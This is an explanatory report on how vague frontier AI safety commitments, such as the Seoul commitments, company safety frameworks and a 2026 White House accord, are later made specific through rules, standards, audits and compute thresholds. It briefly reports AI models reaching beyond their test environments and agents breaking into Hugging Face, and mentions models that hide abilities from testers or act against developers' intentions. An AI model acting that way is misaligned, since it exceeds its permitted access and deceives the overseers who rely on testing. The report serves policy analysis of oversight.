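# How vague AI safety commitments later get made specific

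## Vague safety commitments and who gives them meaning

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to assess severe risks, put adequate safeguards in place, and hold back a model if they cannot make it safe enough. Governments brokered several of these promises, and legislatures in Europe and the United States have since passed laws that address many of the same issues. Few people object to the wording, partly because it leaves so much undecided. Engineers who have tested a model still have to decide whether its safeguards are adequate, and so does an official who wants to know whether the company kept its word.

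A vague safety promise is an open-textured commitment, meaning that its key words leave real cases undecided. Specification is any later act that narrows what the promise requires. A company can specify a promise by putting a number on a risk, a regulator by publishing guidance, and a court by ruling on a case.

### Open texture

The idea comes from legal philosophy. H.L.A. Hart (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*, imagined a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. Everyone agrees that the rule covers cars, buses and motorcycles, which form its settled core. Bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car fall in a disputed margin, because they share some features with the core cases and lack others. The meaning of "vehicle" does not settle these cases, so whoever applies the rule has to make a choice that they can justify with good reasons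 but cannot derive from the text.

Hart argued that careful wording reduces the number of unclear cases but cannot eliminate them, because lawmakers cannot know every combination of facts that the future will bring. Their aims are also incomplete. They never pictured the toy car, so they never decided whether the children's fun should outweigh the peace of the park, and they will not decide until somebody turns up with one. A lawmaker who insists on fixing everything early settles such questions "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart put it.

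Hart had already used the park example in a 1958 exchange with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who did not accept even the settled core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's view that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. His counterexample was a military truck that local people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule's makers wanted to keep it out. Even if the dispute between Hart and Fuller is left unresolved, the example shows why a disputed word in an AI commitment needs to be read together with the purpose of the promise.

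Courts routinely give vague words a more specific meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a 1951 English case, *Garner v Burr*, in which a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, but the appeal court disagreed, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage them whatever they carry. From then on, a wheeled chicken coop counted as a "vehicle", at least for the purposes of that law.

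Ambiguity is a different problem from vagueness, because an ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying man in *Romeo and Juliet* who jokes that tomorrow his friends will find him "a grave man". A promise to test a model before release is ambiguous if "release" could mean either sale to the public or first use by the company's own staff. Picking one meaning resolves the ambiguity, but this doesn't work for "intolerable", which has a single meaning but no clear limit on what it covers.

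Negotiators also leave wording vague on purpose so that they can reach agreement. The United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1441 on Iraq unanimously in November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. The resolution threatened "serious consequences" but did not clearly state whether states could use force. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed that the resolution authorized them to do so, which France and Russia denied. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, argues that the members knew the text would support both positions and accepted it anyway. The practice has some merit. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" crucial to making constitutions, because people disagree so sharply about what is right.

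An interpreter can reasonably ask what the drafters would have wanted if they overlooked a case. But if they saw the case and could not agree on it, they had no shared intention to recover, and anyone who specifies the phrase is renegotiating the commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.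 Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty (MLex, 2025).

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. The signatories agree to assess the risks of their models throughout the models' lives (I), set risk thresholds (II), explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds (III), and say what they will do if a model reaches one (IV). In the extreme, they will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to keep improving their methods (V), assign people and resources to the work (VI), be open about it unless openness would add to the risk or give away sensitive commercial information (VII), and explain what part outsiders play (VIII). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France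 in early 2025.

Under the second duty, which later sections return to repeatedly, each company promises to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system ...". A threshold here is a stated level of capability or risk that requires a stated response. The signatories must also check whether a model has crossed a threshold and how close it is to doing so. They should explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose intolerable risk.

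So the clause is largely a promise to be specific later. On any reading, a model poses an intolerable risk if it would guide any customer through building a working nuclear weapon and nothing would stop it. Beyond such clear cases, the clause leaves four questions open.

The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not which risks count as "severe". Mass-casualty weapons surely qualify. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that costs many people their savings might, and so might a large loss of jobs. Two signatories could disagree about such cases without either one breaking the promise.

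Risk combines the size of a harm with its probability, but the clause contains no probability. One company might therefore set its threshold for intolerable risk at a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe, and another at one in a million.

Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other risk factors. The same system can cross a threshold under one of these measures but not another. For example, a model that can help a novice culture a dangerous virus crosses a threshold based on capability, but it may stay well below a threshold based on remaining risk if the company has a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The text also says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which rules out purely rhetorical thresholds but not much else.

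The phrase "would be deemed" leaves open who decides which risks are intolerable. The law firm Freshfields, in its client summary *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, took this to be the company, describing the risks as those "deemed by it" to be intolerable. The rest of the text supports that reading. Under the fourth duty, the companies go ahead only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below the threshold. Governments and other trusted actors contribute "input", and home governments do so only "as appropriate". A government could still argue that a company breaks the promise if it sets a threshold no reasonable person would accept, but the text provides no procedure for making that argument.

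The text gives one explanation for these gaps, the "evolving state of the science", and allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. This is Hart's point about ignorance of fact, and it was a fair one in 2024. Sixteen companies with different products, on three continents, may also have found it easier to agree on general wording than on specific numbers. The published text does not show how much each reason mattered.

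### What a safety framework is

A safety framework, sometimes called a frontier safety policy, is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the common structure, in which the developer commits in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a given threshold of dangerous capability. For example, a company might name a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and state what level of help would cross the threshold and which tests would reveal it. It would then commit to particular safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers, and to holding the model back until they work.

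Companies were writing such documents before Seoul. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the first appeared in September 2023 and that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. All twelve were among the twenty Seoul signatories. Of the other eight, METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Publishing by a set date was about the most precise promise in the commitments, and ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty companies had not clearly kept it.

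### Five channels of specification

Hart described two ways in which a legal system makes a vague requirement specific. A legislature can require industry to charge a "fair rate" or run a "safe system", but let a rule-making body specify what that involves and delay penalties until it has done so. Or the legislature can require reasonable care and leave the courts to decide afterward who failed to take it. AI commitments become specific in both of these ways and in three others.

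- Standards bodies bring companies, officials and outside experts together to negotiate technical standards, which are documents of requirements precise enough for an assessor to check.
- Regulators issue guidance that tells companies what they will accept as compliance with a general duty.
- Litigation puts a single company's conduct in front of a court, and other companies then treat the ruling as a guide to their own.
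- Peer practice, meaning what comparable companies do, turns into a measure of what a promise requires, since a company that does visibly less than its rivals has to explain why.
- Pressure after incidents pushes companies and governments to settle, in a hurry, points that they had been content to leave open.

The Seoul text explicitly relies on two of these, since its signatories agree to follow "current best practices" and to take account of international standards as they emerge.

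### What follows from breaking each kind of document

How much a specification matters depends on the document that carries it, and people who discuss AI governance often run four kinds together.

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may lose trust or provoke legislation, but the breach has no direct legal consequence. Seven companies made such pledges at the White House in July 2023, and Ee and O'Brien (2023) wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the pledges' force without new legislation was unclear. The Seoul commitments are also voluntary, as is the White House accord of September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. If a company misleads customers or investors about its safety practices, they or a regulator may still have a legal claim, but over the misleading statement rather than the broken pledge.

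The EU's AI Act is a statute and carries penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it against the makers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. It is unclear whether it will do so often, since Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models.

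A legally binding text can still be vague. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises the Act as requiring providers of the most advanced models to take measures against risks that include cyberattack and loss of human control. How much they must do is about as open as anything in the Seoul text, but a company that misjudges it can now be penalised.

A code of practice is drafted under a law and sets out one accepted way to meet that law's general duties. The European Commission states that its code for general-purpose AI "does not impose obligations" of its own. A company that departs from the code therefore doesn't break the law just by doing so, but it has to prove its compliance in another, harder way. The Commission says it will focus on whether companies that sign the code adhere to it, so a lapse by one of them is likely to attract attention early.

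A technical standard has no penalties of its own either. A company that fails to meet one may lose a certificate or breach a contract that requires conformity. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, while others have to show that they comply.

### Dates

These are the main events from the first White House pledges to the end of 2026.

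| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | Ee and O'Brien |
| September 2023 | The first safety frameworks appear | METR |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | UK government |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Xinhua |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign their own safety commitments | Zhang and colleagues |
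| February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments, days before the Paris summit | MLex |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears | European Commission |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 becomes law | Zhang and colleagues |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act becomes law | Zhang and colleagues |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Zhang and colleagues |
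| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Stan |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin | Stan |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Hiscott and Hendrycks |

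## Finding what a commitment leaves open

Anyone applying a vague commitment can begin by splitting it into separate duties, since a single sentence often contains two or three. They can then ask the same seven questions about each duty. The text may answer each question fully, partly or not at all. Suppose a company promises, "We will apply appropriate safeguards to models with dangerous capabilities before wide release."

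- Who must act? The company, though the promise names no person or team who would answer for a failure.
- On what trigger? A model has "dangerous capabilities", but the promise names no test for them.
- Doing what? Applying safeguards, which could mean filters on the model's answers or tighter control over who gets an account.
- By when? Before "wide release". This settles the order of events, but not whether a preview for 50,000 users already counts.
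- Measured how? The only measure is "appropriate". A fuller promise might state what share of harmful requests the safeguards have to block.
- Shown by what evidence? Empty. The company can keep its test results to itself.
- With what consequence? Empty. If the safeguards turn out to be weak, the company doesn't have to delay the release or tell anyone.

Only the words of the commitment, its definitions and the documents it cites should go into a slot. Guesses about what the company meant belong in a separate note, because in the slot they would hide the gap. A slot is half-filled, rather than filled, if two honest people could apply the words to the same facts and reach different answers. The reader then needs to find out whose answer counts.

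A slot can also look filled but achieve little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the duty would have force only if CAISI had enough staff. It therefore helps to ask what happens under each duty if nobody acts. The same comment also warns about the framework's phrase "critical safety incident". A 2022 US law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but four years later it was still not settled which incidents they must report.

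### Recurring gaps

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, examines twelve companies' safety frameworks. Four kinds of gap recur in the passages it quotes.

Evaluative words such as "severe" and "acceptable" leave someone to judge what counts as severe or acceptable. Most of the companies defined thresholds in terms like "meaningful uplift", meaning real extra help from a model to an attacker, without specifying how much help is meaningful. Meta referred to reducing risk to "moderate levels" but did not define "moderate".

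Discretion clauses leave the decision to the company that made the promise. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Any company may already shut down its own system, so the sentence doesn't oblige xAI to do anything. Phrases like "as appropriate" and "if deemed necessary" usually have the same effect.

Other clauses promise to develop a safeguard later. Google DeepMind reported that it was "actively researching approaches" to models with the most worrying ability to work against their developers' intentions. Without a date or a description of the safeguard, the company has no deadline to miss, and nobody outside it can tell whether the work is on track. The statement may still be an honest account of an unsolved problem.

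A company can also measure its risk relative to its competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no more dangerous than existing tools would not cross it. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk "would be small". In that case, Anthropic also had to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release can weaken the requirements for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company when its rivals press ahead. A company can't resolve this dilemma alone, and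 the study suggests that companies may need some way to coordinate.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, producing 780 scores. The criteria come from a proposed AI risk management scheme that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall under four equally weighted headings. Scores range from 0% for a framework that never mentions the point to 100% for an exemplary treatment. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider".

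One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept in each area of danger, and describing a scenario is enough. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds correspond to "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened" nor "severe", so it is unclear whether, for example, an attack that kills fifty people would count. The company also explicitly declined to set a limit for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind received 10% on this criterion, the mark for barely acknowledging a point.

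xAI received 50% on the same criterion. It drew the line at "more than one hundred deaths" or $1 billion of damage, whether cyberterrorists or weapons of mass destruction were the cause, but gave no limit for losing control of a model. Meta received 75% because it described outcomes to prevent in each area, including "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud. An official would find xAI's figures easier to apply than the word "widespread", but the criterion gives more credit for covering every area.

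No company scored above Meta's 22% across all the criteria on risk tolerance. None of the twelve combined the size of a harm with its probability. The study's example of a complete answer is a chance below 1% of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. The companies also explained almost nothing about how they had chosen their limits. The Seoul clause left the companies to decide which risks are intolerable, and this evidence suggests that their frameworks had not yet done so in a way an outsider could check.

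Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark describes the practices of industries with decades of experience.

| Heading | Median | Highest company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
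| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that copies the best clause any of the twelve companies has written on each criterion. It is 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow board committees and internal audit from banking. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is low, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. The ceiling may make the industry look somewhat better than it is, since companies outside the five leading developers wrote the best clause on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company that is far from building a dangerous model can promise a lot while giving up little.

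The scores measure companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company can score badly despite strong private practices, or score well with a detailed framework that it ignores. The criteria also give more credit for having a commitment than for its quality, so a company can earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Two further researchers reviewed every score, and the study publishes its quotations and reasoning so that readers can check them. SaferAI may have a conflict of interest, because it helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

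The ranking is therefore less reliable than the general pattern. A few changed judgements could reverse Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, but they would not turn a median of 18% into a good result. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do, by contrast gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's score here is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

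Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their commitments without a clear explanation. xAI replaced a promise of outside tests of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show outside testers unredacted publications. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but dropped the figure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may reflect learning, or may affect only what a company publishes. A change from "will" to "may" is easy to miss in a long document, but filling in the seven slots for both versions of a framework reveals it.

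Companies also have a legal reason to prefer vague wording. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a developer is less likely to violate a framework that commits it to little.

### The White House accord of September 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is about a page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies run internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

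The table below fills in the slots with terms reported in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. "Empty" means neither account gives anything for the slot.

| Slot | Internal controls | Internal and external audits | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | An internal team, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator | An independent committee of the board |
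| Trigger | Training or deploying a frontier model | Empty | Reports arrive from the control teams and auditors |
| Action | Monitor capabilities and alignment; guard against unintended hacking | Check whether the controls work | Oversee the teams and make sure they fix problems |
| Deadline | Fix problems promptly | Empty | Fix problems promptly |
| Measure | "Robust" | Controls work as intended | Empty |
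| Evidence | Reports to the board committee | Reports to the board committee | Empty |
| Consequence | The company fixes the problem | The company fixes the problem | Empty |

The accord is most specific about who does what. It separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, and it sends both sets of reports to the board. The trigger is less specific because it depends on the word "frontier". Nvidia is best known for making chips but also trains models, and whether the accord requires anything of it depends on whether those models count as frontier.

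The duty on hacking follows a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. Two accounts of the duty word it differently, which affects how strict it is. In Mascellino's account, companies should "ensure" that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, so a single break-in would be a breach. Open Magazine describes controls "seeking to prevent" this, so a company could comply by making a serious effort, even if it failed. Anyone enforcing the duty will have to establish which wording the companies signed.

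The commitment doesn't set a standard for the audits. An auditor can report that a company's monitoring works as intended, but that means little if the company only intended to catch the crudest attacks. It is also unclear how often the auditor must visit, who selects it and what it may see. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which could fill some of these gaps, but the companies under audit will then be developing the standards for their own audits.

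Every report in the scheme goes to a committee of the company's own board. Neither account mentions a duty to publish the findings or send them to a government, so an outsider has no way to learn that a control has failed. Neither mentions a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, though all six companies had already promised to set such thresholds when they signed the Seoul commitments. A demanding reader could combine the two texts and ask the new auditors to check the Seoul thresholds, but the reported terms of the accord don't require this.

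As for the consequences of a breach, Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said that within days he would name someone to oversee it, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They report no powers for the overseer or the committee.

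### The case for the accord's form, and the reply

The administration chose this form deliberately. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in the same article that safety "is how trust is earned", which would give companies a commercial reason to keep their word. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also quoted there, called the accord only "a start". The text says it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

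*Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports a more concrete argument from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who pointed to the multiple layers of auditing and said that boards would "independently review the reports that come from the auditors". The SaferAI scores lend this some support. None of the six signatories had scored above 25% for internal audit, and only OpenAI had scored above 25% for a board committee on risk. If the companies carry out the accord, most of them will have checks that their 2025 frameworks did not promise. Some of the other steps add less, since the companies were already taking them or had already promised them.

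Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves well. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

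The empty slots support Wheeler's point. A company could appoint an auditor, give it a narrow task, send its report to the board and truthfully claim to have kept the accord. The signatories could make this harder without a new law by agreeing at their regular meetings on what an auditor must test and how often. They are less likely to fill the slot for consequences, because they would have to agree on penalties for themselves and give someone else the power to impose them.

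## Deciding what to fix now and what to leave to judgement

Some gaps in a commitment can be filled later, and some are better left open. Whoever interprets the commitment can write a rule, which settles what it requires before anyone acts, or keep a principle, which somebody applies case by case afterwards. For example, "Do not release a model that answers more than 1% of the harmful requests in this test" is a rule, while "Do not release a model without adequate safeguards" is a principle. Legal theorists usually call a principle a "standard", but in AI policy that word more often means a technical standard.

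### What each choice costs

The best-known way to choose between rules and principles comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), he argues that a rule takes more work to create, because its writers have to research the right answer in advance, including for situations that may never arise. A principle takes more work each time someone applies it, because the company has to guess what an official will later decide, and the official then has to work out the answer from scratch. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when cases are frequent and alike.

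Suppose a regulator would have to spend $1,000,000 on research and consultation to turn the principle of "adequate safeguards" into a rule. Suppose also that each case under the principle costs the company and the regulator a combined $50,000 in legal advice and expert time, and that the rule would cut this to $10,000. The rule would save $40,000 per case, so it would break even after 25 cases.

Whether a rule reaches 25 cases depends on how long it lasts. At ten cases a year, a rule that is obsolete after two years saves $800,000, for a net loss of $200,000. If it lasts three years, it saves $1,200,000, for a net gain of $200,000. In a field where testing methods change every few months, a rule's lifetime may matter more than the cost of writing it.

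The number of cases also varies a lot between questions. If each of the twelve companies with a published safety framework decides twice a year whether a new model needs stronger safeguards, that question comes up 24 times a year, and a rule would justify the effort of writing it after about 13 months. A company might only rarely have to decide what to do with a model that deliberately hides its abilities from testers. If that happens once a year across the industry, a rule that took the same effort to write would need 25 years to justify it.

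Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires. A company that would have followed a clear rule might ignore a principle because it can't tell what the principle requires. The figures above don't include this benefit, which favours rules.

A drafter should also treat when to decide something separately from how much detail to include, as *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains. A crude rule might set one maximum test score for every model, while a more detailed rule might set different maximums for different kinds of users. Both settle the matter in advance, so someone who finds a rule too blunt could write a more detailed one instead of going back to a principle.

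### When precise rules make things less certain

Kaplow assumes that a company can look up a rule and know whether it complies. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite disputed this in a 2002 article, *Rules and Principles*. He accepted that rules give more certainty than principles when the conduct is simple and stable and little money is at stake, but argued that principles give more certainty when the conduct is complex and changing and the economic interests are large.

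He reasons that well-funded companies look for gaps between precise rules. Suppose a law covers any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. A company trains two smaller models and merges them. The regulator adds a rule on merging, the company finds another route, and the regulator adds an exception for that. After enough rounds, nobody can confidently predict which rule will govern a new case. A principle such as "test any model that could be dangerous" would clearly have covered the merged model from the start.

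Braithwaite and his colleagues had found some evidence for this in nursing homes. Australian inspectors applied a few dozen broad principles, while American inspectors worked from hundreds of detailed rules. The Australians agreed with one another more, partly because no American inspector could check every rule, so different inspectors checked different ones. Broad principles may not produce as much agreement in AI regulation, because nursing-home inspectors visit many similar homes and can compare notes, whereas there are few AI companies and few officials who have evaluated a frontier model.

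Braithwaite proposed combining a binding principle with rules that show how to satisfy it in ordinary cases. If a company follows a rule in a way that defeats the principle, the principle takes precedence. He thought this would work best where regulators and companies regularly discussed hard cases and developed a shared sense of what the principle meant.

Principles have problems of their own. *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), which draws largely on financial regulation, describes seven paradoxes, several of which apply readily to AI. Principles leave companies free to choose how to comply, but nervous companies may all copy the same cautious approach. Companies take a principle seriously only if the regulator enforces it, but if the regulator punishes honest misjudgements, companies will demand detailed rules. Principles can help a regulator and a company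 discuss what matters, or hinder them if the two sides understand the words differently.

Black considers the paradox about trust the most important. Principles can build trust between companies and regulators, but they also depend on that trust to work. A company has to believe that the regulator won't reinterpret the principle after the fact, and the regulator has to believe that the company is trying to meet the principle's aim. AI companies have quietly weakened their own frameworks, so it is hard to see where this trust would come from.

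Financial regulators relied heavily on principles before the 2008 crisis. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, concludes that the crisis badly damaged the reputation of principles, but that detailed rules "did not fare much better". The crisis therefore gives a drafter little reason to prefer either form.

### Starting with principles and moving towards rules

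*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this older debate to frontier AI. It treats the choice as a spectrum, from a requirement like "AI systems should be safe and secure" to a duty to test for dangerous capabilities under a named protocol. For each safety practice, it recommends that policymakers first set a limit on how specific the requirement should be, then decide who should specify it. It does this for nine practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and the reporting of vulnerabilities.

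They recommend that governments begin with high-level principles, closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. Over time, the requirements should probably become more like rules. The recommendation depends on several assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are better placed than regulators to invent better practices.

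Under these assumptions, a regulator loses little by writing a test for a particular danger into a rule once experts agree on the method and it has stayed the same for a few years. Methods could settle sooner for securing model weights, where companies can borrow from ordinary computer security, than for detecting a model that deceives its testers.

The close oversight is essential to the proposal. A government that adopts the principles without the oversight in effect lets each company write its own rules, much as the Seoul commitments did. Oversight also requires staff, and the European Commission's evaluation unit is small. The proposal sets no date for the move to rules, and companies that like the flexibility have an incentive to say the science isn't ready. A drafter can guard against this by setting a deadline for the regulator to either write the rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

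### Training compute as a proxy for danger

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous a model is, so rules have to rely on a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with the danger. A proxy fails if dangerous models fall on the wrong side of the threshold, or if companies change the number without changing the danger. Banks did this with capital ratios by moving into assets that the formula treated as safer than they were.

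AI laws mostly decide which models they cover by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier AI law. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it is a single number that a developer can estimate before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists.

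This proxy's weakness became much clearer on 4 December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 outside regulation.

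The largest models may still be above the line. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that McCandlish had only said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. But a law that covers only a company's largest model will miss any smaller one that is nearly as capable.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold could burden smaller developers and so help richer ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he associated leading models with about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more. McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since some leading models evidently needed far less. The worry about small companies is easier to address, because a law can combine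 compute with a second condition. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A lower threshold will also go out of date if algorithms keep improving. The EU's law handles this better than a fixed threshold alone would, because crossing 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model is among the most capable. The company can argue that its model isn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. This is close to Braithwaite's combination, with a number for ordinary cases and a principle for cases the number would misclassify.

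### The proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI suggested a different proxy in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

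perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

For example, if a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often report the same information as "loss", which is the part inside the brackets with its minus sign.

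OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented perplexity as a way to advance the White House accord's promise of shared standards, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built a broader proposal on this measure. *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke a limit, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

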